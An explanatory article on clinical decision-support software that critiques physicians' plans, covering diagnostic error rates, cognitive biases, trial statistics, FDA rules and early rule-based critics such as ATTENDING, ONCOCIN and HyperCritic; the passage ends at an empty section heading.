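# Clinical decision-support AI that critiques a physician's reasoning: how it is designed and whether it reduces errors

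## Diagnostic errors, treatment errors and decision-support software

Clinical decision support is software that analyses a patient's data and advises the clinician on the patient's care. Most such programs remind, warn or suggest an answer. A smaller group, called critiquing systems or critics, also takes in the clinician's existing plan (the working diagnosis, the tests ordered and the treatment chosen) and comments on it. The first critics, in the 1980s, ran on hand-written rules. The newest run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read and write free text. The case for building them is that clinicians' plans go wrong fairly often, and the information needed to catch the mistake is often already in the record.

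### What counts as an error

The most widely used definition of diagnostic error comes from a 2015 US National Academy of Medicine report, according to *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025). The report defines diagnostic error as a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. A correct diagnosis can therefore be an error if it comes too late or if nobody tells the patient.

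Whether a diagnosis was timely is often hard to judge. *Defining Diagnostic Errors and Diagnostic Performance*, from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), points out that most conditions have no accepted standard for how long a diagnosis should take, and that waiting is sometimes the best course. Diagnosing bronchitis in a patient with a blood clot in the lung is clearly an error, but waiting two weeks before scanning a patient with a headache may or may not be. Measured error rates therefore depend heavily on how long a delay must be to count as an error. In cancer studies, Newman-Toker notes, they range from under 10% when only long delays count to over 50% when short ones do.

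Treatment errors include wrong operations and omitted treatments, but researchers have mostly counted medication errors. *How to Prevent or Reduce Prescribing Errors* defines a medication error as a failure in the treatment process that harms the patient or could do so. This includes a pharmacist dispensing the wrong medicine or a nurse giving the wrong dose, as well as a physician prescribing badly. A program that reads the physician's plan can catch only the prescribing errors. *PRN Medicines Optimization and Nurse Education* explicitly includes these in its definition, as "the use of an incorrect plan of action to achieve a given aim".

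### How often plans go wrong

Harm from medicines is easier to count than harm from diagnostic errors. In *Preventable medication harm across health care settings*, a meta-analysis of 81 studies covering 285,687 patients, 3% of patients suffered preventable harm from medicines. The rate was 7% in intensive care and 11% in care settings for elderly patients. Results varied between the studies far more than chance would explain, so the 3% is not an estimate for any particular hospital. It also excludes errors that did no harm.

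A wrong dose can be checked in the chart, but a missed diagnosis looks like an ordinary one until the patient comes back. Researchers therefore look for diagnostic errors with several imperfect methods. *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* lists malpractice claims, autopsies, questionnaires, incident reports and case reviews among them.

Case review is the most common way to measure diagnostic error in hospitals. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), two internists reviewed the files of 347 randomly ordered patients from the medical wards of five Swiss hospitals. They read each file chronologically to limit hindsight bias (the tendency to see an outcome as foreseeable once it is known) and scored it on a 13-item questionnaire, whose last item asks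 whether the team missed a diagnostic opportunity. They found at least one error in 52 patients (15%), 43 of whom were harmed. But the two reviewers had independently flagged the same patient only 18 times. Most of the other cases came from 48 files on which they had disagreed and which they settled in discussion with senior colleagues. This dependence on judgement matters for any trial that uses diagnostic error as its outcome.

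Other researchers estimate diagnostic errors from admissions data instead of judgement. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* covers 122,289 stroke admissions, of which 9.7% followed an earlier emergency visit that might have been a missed stroke. About 4.0% would have had such a visit by coincidence, which leaves 5.7% as potential diagnostic errors.

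Chart-based counts probably run low. Newman-Toker cites work at two academic emergency departments, where researchers who followed patients prospectively, including by telephone, found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as researchers who reviewed charts afterwards. With that caution, the figures for ordinary care are fairly similar: 5.2% in US emergency departments, 6.3% in primary care and 7.2% (harmful errors only) among medical inpatients at one Boston hospital. OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* gives a higher estimate of up to 15% of all diagnoses.

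### The estimate of 795,000 seriously harmed patients

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis, which is the most quoted figure. The team calculated it from rates rather than by counting patients. For example, about 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year. Clinical studies suggest that clinicians at first miss 17.5% of these strokes (166,000) and that 9.8% of all stroke patients (94,000) suffer serious harm as a result. The team repeated this for 14 other dangerous diseases and used average rates for the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers, which gave 603,000 serious harms. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of all serious misdiagnosis harm to those three categories, so the team divided 603,000 by 0.758 to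 estimate the total.

The figure of 795,000 is the central estimate in a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, though some papers, including *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2024), write "up to 795,000". There are decent reasons to think the estimate is too high. It counts hospital patients for whom the dangerous disease was only a secondary diagnosis, and without them the total falls to 549,000. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) judged the lower figure closer to the truth in an editorial in the same journal, *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* They also traced the harm rate to five studies, which found 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of those studies had asked physicians to recall an error, and physicians tend to recall the serious ones. Since some of these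 patients would have died anyway, they prefer to say that errors contributed to the harm.

Newman-Toker has since moved the other way, to about 909,000, by updating the number of visits. A range of half a million to a million seems fair. The risk varies widely by disease, which matters for software. Clinicians miss 1.5% of heart attacks but 35.6% of aortic aneurysms and tears and 62.1% of spinal abscesses. The estimate covers only missed or delayed diagnoses, so it leaves out harm from needless tests and from treating diseases that patients do not have. A program that raises many doubts could easily increase that harm.

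### Where a plan goes wrong

Clinicians take a history, examine the patient, order and read tests, make a diagnosis, choose a treatment and follow up, and a case from Marx and colleagues involves nearly every step. A patient came in with diarrhoea, weight loss and signs of gut bleeding. The team found a narrowed bowel, scheduled a procedure to widen it, and paused rivaroxaban, a blood thinner the patient took because of extensive past clots. Three days later the patient had sharp chest pain on breathing in, and their blood oxygen dropped. As the patient got worse, the team suspected pneumonia, but a chest X-ray showed no sign of it and they continued to monitor the patient. Later that day the patient fainted, and a CT scan showed clots in both lungs.

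The reviewers faulted the team for giving too little weight to the history and too much to a competing diagnosis, not following up the examination findings, and ordering the scan late. Pausing a blood thinner in a bleeding patient is defensible, but it makes a new clot more likely, which is a reason to check more carefully for one during follow-up. Multiple failures like these were typical, and the reviewers found an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error. In 40 of the 52 patients, the team had not considered the correct diagnosis or had considered it late, and in 31 they had not ordered a necessary test or had delayed it.

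A clinician can end up with a wrong plan because of missing knowledge, missing data or faulty reasoning. A physician may not know that dizziness can be the main symptom of a stroke, or may not see an allergy recorded only at another hospital. In other cases, the clinician has both the knowledge and the data and still draws the wrong conclusion. The clot case seems to be one of these, since the earlier clots, the paused drug and the chest pain were all on file before anyone ordered the scan. A reference text can supply knowledge and a well-placed question can bring out missing data, but catching faulty reasoning requires checking the conclusion against the data, which is what a critic does.

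The share of diagnostic errors that involve faulty reasoning is uncertain. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites work by Graber and colleagues in which cognitive factors contributed to 74% of diagnostic errors. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, cite a review of malpractice claims over missed or delayed emergency diagnoses that puts the share at 96%. Both figures come from retrospective file reviews, and the categories of error overlap, since a physician often fails to order a test because the diagnosis never came to mind. Efforts to train physicians to reason better have had discouraging results. Hartigan and colleagues describe several experiments in which telling physicians to slow down did not improve their accuracy. Much of the appeal of an outside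 check is that people are bad at noticing their own biases as they occur.

### Forms of decision support

Four forms come up repeatedly in the literature:

- Reminders prompt the clinician to do something that is due, such as a vaccination or a repeat blood test.
- Drug alerts appear when a prescription conflicts with an allergy, another medicine or a test result.
- Diagnosis generators take the patient's findings and return a list of conditions that could explain them, which physicians call a differential diagnosis.
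- Language-model chat tools answer free-text questions about a case, and vendors now sell versions for clinicians alongside the general-purpose ones.

*Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports research in which a dose-checking tool outperformed general-purpose models. Doximity, which makes the tool, ran the comparison, so the result needs some care.

Decision support has reduced medication errors, though not every system works. According to Hartigan and colleagues, the better ones run automatically within the physician's normal workflow and recommend something the physician can act on immediately.

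### Anchoring, automation bias and alert fatigue

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first opinion one forms or hears. Hartigan and colleagues describe a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes whose left leg is painful, warm and red. The pattern fits a skin infection, but a physician who settles on that diagnosis immediately may never consider the patient's recent surgery, days of immobility and contraceptive pills, which all point to a clot in a deep vein.

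Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the data should have led one to reject it. For example, a radiologist who sees a faint shadow on a chest X-ray and would normally ask for a CT scan might let it pass because the software has not marked it. AHRQ warns that time pressure and heavy workload make automation bias worse, yet hospitals often buy such software to relieve those pressures.

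Alert fatigue is clinicians' growing habit of ignoring warnings because too many are unhelpful. A physician who has dismissed thirty trivial drug-interaction warnings in one shift may also dismiss a warning about a new antibiotic that will strengthen the effect of the patient's blood thinner and could cause a serious bleed.

The reason to have software critique a physician's reasoning is anchoring, the tendency to stick with an early impression. Such software can fail because of automation bias, in which physicians trust it too much, or alert fatigue, in which they start to ignore its warnings.

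### Reading the trial figures

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients suffer a diagnostic error when their physicians work without a critic, compared with 80 of 1,000 when their physicians use one. The error rate falls from 10% to 8%, an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 20% (2/10). The relative reduction sounds better but doesn't show how common the error was. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the absolute reduction, or 1/0.02 = 50, so physicians must use the critic on 50 patients to prevent one error.

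The odds ratio compares odds, meaning patients with an error divided by patients without:

(80/920) ÷ (100/900) ≈ 0.78

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, here 0.80, when errors are rare, but it exaggerates the difference when they are common. For example, a fall from 50% to 40% is also a 20% relative reduction, but its odds ratio is 0.67.

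A confidence interval gives the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the 2-point reduction, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points. This interval includes zero, so the trial does not establish whether the critic works. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same rates, the interval would be 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Trials need far more patients to detect a change in patient outcomes (what happened to the patient) than in process outcomes (how clinicians delivered or recorded the care). Newman-Toker puts the share of Boston inpatients severely harmed by a diagnostic error at 1.1%. A trial would need roughly 32,000 patients per group to detect a 20% relative reduction in that share at conventional levels of significance and power.

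Many trials of decision support also randomise clinicians, or whole clinics, instead of patients. If a physician used the critic for only some patients, what the physician learned from it would carry over to the others and hide part of the effect. Randomising by physician or clinic makes the estimate less precise, because patients of the same physician tend to have similar outcomes. To account for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per physician and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between physicians. With 20 physicians per group, 50 patients each and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1.98. The 1,000 patients in each group then give about as much information as 505 patients randomised individually, and the interval around the 2-point reduction widens to between −1.5 and 5.5.

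## How a critique differs from an answer

A critiquing system takes the patient's case and the clinician's plan and returns comments on the plan. An answer-giving system takes only the case and returns a diagnosis, a ranked list of diagnoses or a treatment. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, identifies the user's plan as the input that separates critics from other advisory programs.

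One way to distinguish a critic from an answer-giving system is to change the physician's plan for the same patient. The critic's comments should change because the new plan may have different faults, while the other system will return the same answer because it never receives the plan. By this test, a drug-allergy alert is a very simple critic. An alarm that uses vital signs to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) is not, because it goes off regardless of the physician's plan. A chat tool can be either, depending on whether the physician enters a diagnosis along with the findings.

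Clinicians do not always have to enter their plan by hand, because their orders and notes often contain it. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, cites studies by van der Lei that found existing medical records held enough data to generate useful critiques.

A comparative critic works out its own solution and comments on where the physician's plan differs from it, while an analytical critic checks the plan against rules or known errors without producing a solution of its own. The designers of a comparative critic, or of almost any critic that runs on a language model, have to decide how much of the critic's answer to reveal.

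### One case at six levels of intervention

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden, tearing chest pain. The physician suspects a heart attack and plans to give heparin, a blood thinner. The nurse took his blood pressure only in the right arm. Nobody has considered an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart.

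In a dissection, blood enters through a tear in the artery wall and forces its layers apart. The pain is often at its worst from the first moment. If the split narrows the artery to one arm, the blood pressure in that arm drops, and if it blocks an artery supplying the heart, the test results can look like those of an ordinary heart attack. Heparin, which helps in a heart attack by stopping clots from growing, can turn a contained bleed into a fatal one in a dissection.

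| Level | What the physician would see | What the physician still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Everything |
| Flag for missing data | "No blood pressure on file for the left arm." | Why the left arm matters |
| Question | "What else could cause pain that was sudden and tearing from the start?" | The other diagnoses, and which of them fits |
| Objection with reasons | "Heparin may be unsafe. Sudden, tearing pain is unusual for a heart attack, and the left arm's blood pressure is missing." | Which diagnosis would explain both points |
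| Alternative | "Consider aortic dissection. Measure the left arm and scan the aorta before giving heparin." | Whether the suggestion is right |
| Full answer | "Probable aortic dissection. Withhold heparin, lower heart rate and blood pressure, order an urgent CT scan of the aorta, call a heart surgeon." | Whether to agree |

When critiquing software gives no warning, the physician cannot tell whether it found nothing wrong, had no rule for the situation or found a possible problem too uncertain to display. A physician who relies on warnings may well take their absence as approval.

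The flag for missing data is almost always correct, but a busy physician could easily mistake it for a complaint about paperwork. It can also mislead, because many patients with an aortic dissection have equal pressures in both arms, and a normal reading on the left might lead the physician to rule out dissection too early.

The objection is harder to classify because it can give the answer away. Few conditions combine tearing pain, unequal arm pressures and a danger from blood thinners, so an experienced emergency physician would probably think of a dissection within seconds of reading the objection in the table. The reasons for doubting the heart attack are largely the evidence for the dissection, so software cannot show them without revealing the answer, and removing them would leave the physician with nothing to check. A junior physician who has never seen a dissection might get only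 a vague sense of worry from the same words, so how much an objection reveals depends on the reader as well as the wording. This also complicates experiments, since a critic that improves accuracy may have done so by revealing the diagnosis.

An answer-giving system never sees the heparin order. It might rank a dissection first, but the physician would still have to notice that this makes the heparin dangerous. Or it might rank a heart attack first, since heart attacks are far more common, and the physician would take that as confirmation. A critic with a single rule linking tearing pain to blood thinners would object to the order either way. However, the rule would also fire for patients with tearing pain who really are having a heart attack, and delaying their treatment could harm them.

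### Arguments for critiquing

The most common argument for a critique is that the physician forms an opinion before the software displays one, and still makes the final decision. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a hospital physician named Patel describes opening a chart to find a sepsis alert already there. Patel would then ask why the alert had fired instead of what might be wrong with the patient, and saw antibiotics started because an alert had suggested infection. This is one physician's impression, but it is a clear example of anchoring on a machine's opinion.

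Letting physicians keep the decision also spares them some irritation. Irandoust recounts that physicians who used ONCOCIN, an early program that recommended cancer treatments, complained most often about having to override its suggestions. Its designers concluded that the physician should propose a treatment first, and that the program should comment only if its own plan differed in a way that mattered. Newer systems have a similar problem. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinicians often find predictive tools pointing them to patients they are already worried about, which adds work. A system that comments only when it disagrees with the physician avoids this.

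The downside of committing first is that the physician then has a position to defend. Irandoust cites experiments by Klaczynski and colleagues in which people accepted information that fitted their beliefs with little scrutiny and looked for flaws in information that threatened them. A critiquing system therefore reduces anchoring on the machine's opinion but may strengthen anchoring on the physician's own.

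In Irandoust's review, the best experimental evidence for critiquing comes from a program that Guerlain and colleagues built to help laboratory practitioners identify antibodies in a patient's blood. One version automated part of the task, and the other monitored the practitioner's work and pointed out errors. When the program's knowledge was adequate, the two groups made errors at statistically similar rates. On a case that the program's knowledge did not cover, the misdiagnosis rate was 29% higher with the automated version, and the harm appeared at every level of practitioner skill. This finding rests on one case in a highly structured laboratory task, so it is suggestive at best for physicians making open-ended diagnoses.

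A critic can also work with partial knowledge. A spell checker, for example, can find mistakes in a letter it could not have written. In a study that Irandoust cites, a kitchen-design critic with only 24 rules helped both amateur and professional designers. Hagglund adds that a critic can be used even when experts disagree, because it can check a plan against several schools of thought without picking one.

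There is some evidence from medicine that a critic can work with incomplete information. Kuilboer and colleagues had human reviewers critique general practitioners' care in 87 visits, to simulate the software they hoped to build. The reviewers often lacked information and asked for more 90 times. The practitioners supplied it for 64% of the requests, after which the reviewers left 74% of their comments unchanged and added 15 new ones. Software may handle missing information less well than people do.

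Rhein-Desel and Puppe, whom Irandoust cites, thought critiquing unpromising for domains as complex as medical diagnosis, and Irandoust suspects that partial knowledge does not help enough there. Hagglund points out that a critic is typically harder to build than a conventional system, because it must know enough to find a good solution and also be able to comment on many other plans. The argument that a critic can be useful with only partial knowledge was strongest when experts had to write every rule by hand, and it carries less weight now that language models have broad medical knowledge.

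In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Perry Miller (1983) introduced ATTENDING, a program that critiqued plans for anaesthesia, and argued that this approach had social, medical and medicolegal advantages over programs that simulate a physician's decisions. Miller wrote that such simulations in effect try to tell physicians how to practise medicine. The social argument is that physicians resent this and will not use the software. The medical argument is that many cases have several acceptable plans with different risks, and a critiquing program can discuss those risks without insisting on its own choice. The medicolegal argument is that the physician is responsible for the decision and should therefore make it.

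The medicolegal argument may also count against a critic. In *What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals*, a qualitative study, some clinicians feared that judges and lawyers without medical training would measure them against the software's advice, and that physicians would follow the advice to protect themselves. A critic could make this worse because, if the man with chest pain died after receiving heparin, a recorded objection to that order would look more damning than a general list of diagnoses the physician never opened. Brodkin, who replies to Patel in The Hospitalist's article, sees such records as a benefit because hospitals can learn from them.

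More recently, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that people tend either to accept a recommendation without much thought or to dismiss it, and that adding an explanation does little to help because it only justifies the machine's choice. Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which the user suggests hypotheses and the software presents the evidence for and against each one without making a recommendation. For the man with chest pain, the physician might enter "heart attack" and see the patient's age and abnormal heart tracing listed in favour, and the sudden onset and tearing quality of the pain listed against. The physician could then enter "dissection" and compare the evidence.

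Sivaraman and colleagues built something close to this for sepsis. Their software finds 100 past patients who resemble the current one. The physician selects a plan, such as giving fluids but no drugs to raise blood pressure, and the screen shows how patients who received that plan fared, how common it was and whether its risk differed significantly from that of other plans. Since the physician can try each plan and look for the lowest risk, the software can reveal a recommendation without stating one, much as an objection can. The team had 25 physicians think aloud while working through four cases each, using this and six other designs. The physicians used the information to resolve contradictions and consider alternatives, among other things. The study traced their reasoning, so it does not establish that their decisions improved.

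### Arguments against withholding the answer

Language models working alone now often outscore physicians on written cases, which makes it fair to ask why anyone should withhold their answers. The usual reply is that models still make mistakes, and physicians catch fewer of them when they see an answer first. Whether this justifies withholding depends on how often the software is wrong. Let *w* be the share of cases in which it is wrong. Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which physicians' error rate falls when correct advice arrives as an answer instead of a critique, and *l* the number of points by which it rises when wrong advice does. Answers then lead to fewer errors overall when

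(1 − *w*) × *g* > *w* × *l*, or equivalently *w* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

With invented values of 5 percentage points for *g* and 30 for *l*, the critique is better when the software is wrong in more than 5/35, or about 14%, of cases. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, giving answers prevents 4.5 errors per 100 patients and causes 3, so answers are better. If it is wrong in 20%, answers prevent 4 errors and cause 6, so the critique is better.

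More accurate software therefore strengthens the case for giving answers, but two things could offset this. Physicians may check less carefully as the software improves, which would raise *l*. And *g* could be close to zero, as in the antibody study, where the two versions performed similarly when the program's knowledge was adequate. If a critique conveys correct advice as well as an answer does, there is little reason to prefer answers at any level of accuracy. Experiments would need to test whether it does. A designer can also avoid much of the dilemma by having the physician commit to a plan before seeing the full answer and its reasons. This keeps the physician's first opinion independent and adds only the time needed to record it.

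A second objection comes from a widely cited review by Kawamoto, Houlihan, Balas and Lobach (2005), *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*. The team analysed 70 trials, in 68% of which decision support significantly improved clinical practice. Four features independently predicted success:

- The support reached clinicians automatically as part of their workflow.
- It arrived at the time and place of the decision.
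- It recommended an action instead of only giving an assessment.
- A computer generated it.

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice. The review's example of the third feature is a system that recommends an antidepressant rather than only identifying the patient as depressed.

This is good evidence against vague critiques, but weaker evidence against critics in general. A critic can recommend an action without giving a diagnosis, for instance by telling the physician to measure blood pressure in the left arm before starting heparin. By the review's standard, that message is probably better than one that only states that the patient has a high risk of dissection, even though the risk statement reveals more of the answer. The review also compares different trials, so systems that recommended actions may have differed from the rest in other ways, and it did not compare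 critics with systems that give answers. It did find some direct experimental support for asking clinicians to record their reasons when they reject a recommendation, which is a step towards the kind of exchange that critics are meant to produce.

  

Withholding the answer is harder to defend when the clinician has not thought of the right diagnosis, as happened in most of the errors that Marx and colleagues found in Swiss hospitals. Evidence against a heart attack does not by itself suggest a dissection, and evaluative AI would never raise it if it weighed only the user's own hypotheses. A question may remind a physician of a disease they know but have overlooked, though it does little for one who has never learned to recognise it.

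Software should intervene more directly as the danger to the patient increases. When the patient is stable and a wrong guess would do little harm, it could ask a question first, then name the diagnosis if the physician's reply does not address the concern. If the physician is about to give heparin to a patient who may have a torn aorta, the software should name the dissection immediately, because withholding the answer to protect the physician's reasoning would put the patient at risk.

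### US regulation of decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some decision-support software legally counts as a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software escapes that category if it meets four criteria. FDA explains how it reads them in guidance, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current version. The agency issued it on 29 January 2026, with a minor correction to a version from 6 January that had itself replaced the 2022 text. To stay outside the device category, software must:

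- not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing;
- display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines;
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient;
- enable the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

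The fourth criterion applies most directly to critics. To meet it, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted data. Developers may use other methods to meet the criterion, but the criterion itself is law. FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Like AHRQ, FDA expects automation bias to get worse under time pressure.

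The critique format does not by itself change a product's status, since none of the criteria depends on whether the clinician proposed a plan first. Some simple critics that compare a plan with the patient's data fall outside the device category. FDA's examples include software that flags low potassium when a physician prescribes digoxin (a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low) and software that warns against giving certain beta-blockers to patients with asthma. But FDA classes software as a device if it uses reported heart-tracing findings and blood tests to identify possible heart attacks, because its output is a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision. By the same logic, a critic that flagged the heparin order because of a possible dissection would almost certainly be a device, even if it phrased the warning as a question.

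Critiquing may still make the fourth criterion easier to meet, because an objection with reasons shows the clinician its basis, unlike a bare flag or an unexplained objection. But any regulatory advantage over answer-giving systems has shrunk. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific output instead of a list of options. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, so the agency could reverse the policy. Gonzalez and Newberger, both lawyers, warn that software offering likely diagnoses could put patients at risk if nobody has properly validated it.

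FDA may later issue rules written for language models. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper open for comment until 19 October 2026, proposes no change in policy. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

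## How rule-based systems criticise a plan

Before language models, a critiquing program could comment only on what its builders had written as rules or stored as facts. The builders also had to choose between comparative and analytical critique, which largely determined how much they had to write and which mistakes the program would miss.

### Comparative and analytical critique

A comparative critic works out its own plan from the patient's data, compares it with the clinician's, and reports the differences that are large enough to matter. It needs the knowledge to solve the whole case, but it can catch a mistake that nobody foresaw because any departure from its own plan shows up. Its typical failure is to criticise a plan that is different but equally good. Irandoust adds that when the two plans differ fundamentally, the program can report that its own gives good results but cannot explain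 what is wrong with the clinician's.

An analytical critic checks the clinician's plan one element at a time. It looks up the rules that apply to each element, tests their conditions against the patient's data and reports each rule that the plan breaks. Its builders need to write rules only for the mistakes they want it to catch. A rule can include the reason for it, which makes the comment easy to explain. But the program misses every mistake for which nobody wrote a rule, and it will usually accept a sensible-looking treatment for the wrong disease.

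### Comparing two plans: ATTENDING and ONCOCIN

ATTENDING, Perry Miller's anaesthesia program, is a comparative critic. The physician enters the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and an anaesthetic plan. According to Irandoust, the program breaks that plan into goals and subgoals and evaluates them from the top down, using its own solution generator at each point.

Suppose a patient with asthma needs emergency surgery soon after a meal. A breathing tube protects the lungs from stomach contents, but inserting one can set off an asthma attack. Using a tube and avoiding one both carry a real risk, so a program that marked either choice as an error would mislead the anaesthetist. ATTENDING instead describes the risks of the chosen plan and how they trade off against those of the alternatives. Miller considered this central to the approach, and it partly fixes the usual weakness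 of comparative critics. The program's first users were trainee anaesthetists, who used it experimentally.

Miller's group went on to develop critics for ventilator settings, high blood pressure and the causes of fainting, along with Essential-ATTENDING, a general tool for building critics in other fields (NIH, 1985). Physicians could dial in to HT-Advisor, a critic for high blood pressure, through the American Medical Association's electronic network. They could describe a patient and the drugs they intended to prescribe, and receive either approval or suggested changes.

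ONCOCIN, the cancer-treatment program whose users disliked overriding its suggestions, had an easier task because its patients were on written protocols. A protocol specifies the drugs, the doses and the reductions to make when, for example, a patient's white blood cell count falls. The critiquing version, which Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe described in 1983, works out its own treatment from the protocol and compares it with the physician's. If the protocol calls for a reduced dose and the physician orders a full one, the program can point to the blood count that requires the reduction.

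This design does not have to work out what the physician is trying to do, which was a problem for most later critiquing systems. As van der Lei (1991) explains in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, the program rests on the assumption that the physician intends to follow the protocol. It can therefore object only to departures from the protocol. A physician who lowers a dose because a frail patient has asked for gentler treatment would get the same comment as one who has misread the table.

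### Writing the objections in advance: ASTI and AIDA

The French ASTI project started with a comparative critic and had to rebuild it. Its program checks general practitioners' prescriptions for chronic conditions linked to heart disease and stroke against national guidelines. Early versions worked out which drugs the guideline recommended and raised an alert if the prescribed drug was not among them. Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues (2010) report in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* that this method detected departures from the guideline well but could not explain them.

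One example is a recommendation for early type 2 diabetes to prescribe metformin first, and an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor (a drug that slows the digestion of starch) if metformin fails. When a physician prescribed the inhibitor first, an older program could only display that metformin was the first-line treatment. It could not identify the inhibitor as a reasonable drug chosen too early, because it generated its recommendation without taking the prescription into account.

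The rebuilt program uses rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then make this criticism", which a separate algorithm generates from the guideline. Number the lines of treatment in a recommendation from 1 to *N*, and treat every drug it leaves out as line *N* + 1. Let *x* be the line the patient has reached, given which treatments have already failed or caused side effects, and *y* the line the physician has prescribed. The program objects whenever *y* > *x*, so the number of rules is

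*N* + (*N* − 1) + … + 1 = *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

The diabetes example has two lines of treatment, so it has three rules. The program builds each message from a sentence about the drug prescribed, which depends on *y*, and a sentence about what to prescribe instead, which depends on *x*. A physician who prescribes the inhibitor too early now reads that it is a second-line treatment and that the guideline recommends metformin first.

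Guidelines also leave out a lot that physicians take for granted, so Lamy and colleagues added eight general recommendations. For example, a physician should not prescribe a drug again if the patient could not tolerate it, or combine two drugs of the same class. In total, the algorithm turned 130 recommendations from five guidelines into 403 rules.

When the program criticises a plan, it also runs the same rules on every treatment in the guideline and suggests any that break none of them. An analytical critic with enough rules can therefore find an answer by elimination, which makes the two methods less distinct.

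AIDA, the antibody program that Guerlain and colleagues built, checks the practitioner's reasoning as well as the conclusion. Before a transfusion, the laboratory has to find out which antibodies in the patient's blood would attack donated red cells. The practitioner mixes the patient's serum with a panel of red cells whose surface markers are known. If a cell carrying a certain marker does not react, the patient probably has no antibody against that marker, and the practitioner rules it out on the screen. AIDA can therefore follow the elimination step by step, and it looks for four kinds of problem:

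- Errors of commission and omission: the practitioner rules out an antibody that the results do not exclude, or fails to rule out one that they do.
- An incomplete protocol: the practitioner gives an answer without completing a standard step, such as testing whether the patient's own red cells carry the marker. People rarely make antibodies against their own markers.
- An answer that contradicts the data: the proposed antibody would not produce the reactions on the panel.
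- An answer that contradicts prior probabilities: the proposed antibody fits the reactions but is very rare, so a commoner explanation deserves another look.

These checks back each other up. A practitioner who wrongly rules out the true antibody and ignores the warning will probably reach an answer that another check flags, because it does not fit the reactions or is implausibly rare. Few medical tasks show the practitioner's reasoning this clearly, so most critiquing systems have much less information about it.

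### Reading the plan from the record: HyperCritic

HyperCritic, which Johan van der Lei built in Rotterdam, reviews the treatment of any patient whose record contains a diagnosis of high blood pressure. It takes its data from ELIAS, an electronic record that many Dutch general practitioners (GPs) used in place of paper, and does not ask the physician for input. It first converts the record into a standard form, replacing brand names with generic ones and marking each test result as low, normal or high. It then compares the prescriptions at each visit with those at earlier visits to detect what the physician did, such as starting a drug, raising a dose or replacing one drug with another.

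Each action triggers a set of checks, which van der Lei groups into four tasks:

| Task | What HyperCritic looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A missing step that should precede the action | No cholesterol test before the first drug |
| Selection | A reason why the action may be a poor choice | A dose that is too high, or a drug the patient should avoid |
| Monitoring | An overdue follow-up measurement | No potassium test during treatment with certain diuretics |
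| Responding | A finding that calls for a reaction | A symptom that the drug may have caused |

In one case a patient had taken metoprolol, a beta-blocker, for 11 days when the GP recorded agitated depression and switched the patient to pindolol, a related drug. HyperCritic made three comments. The starting dose of pindolol was 15 mg, above the recommended range of 7.5 to 10 mg. Metoprolol needs at least 14 days before a physician can judge its effect. Both drugs can, in rare cases, cause depression.

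The comment about depression is the valuable one, because the GP may have replaced one cause of the depression with another. The comment about the 14 days is probably irrelevant, since the GP may well have stopped metoprolol because of the depression and not because it had failed to lower the blood pressure, and HyperCritic had no way to tell which.

### Inferring the physician's goal: TraumaTIQ

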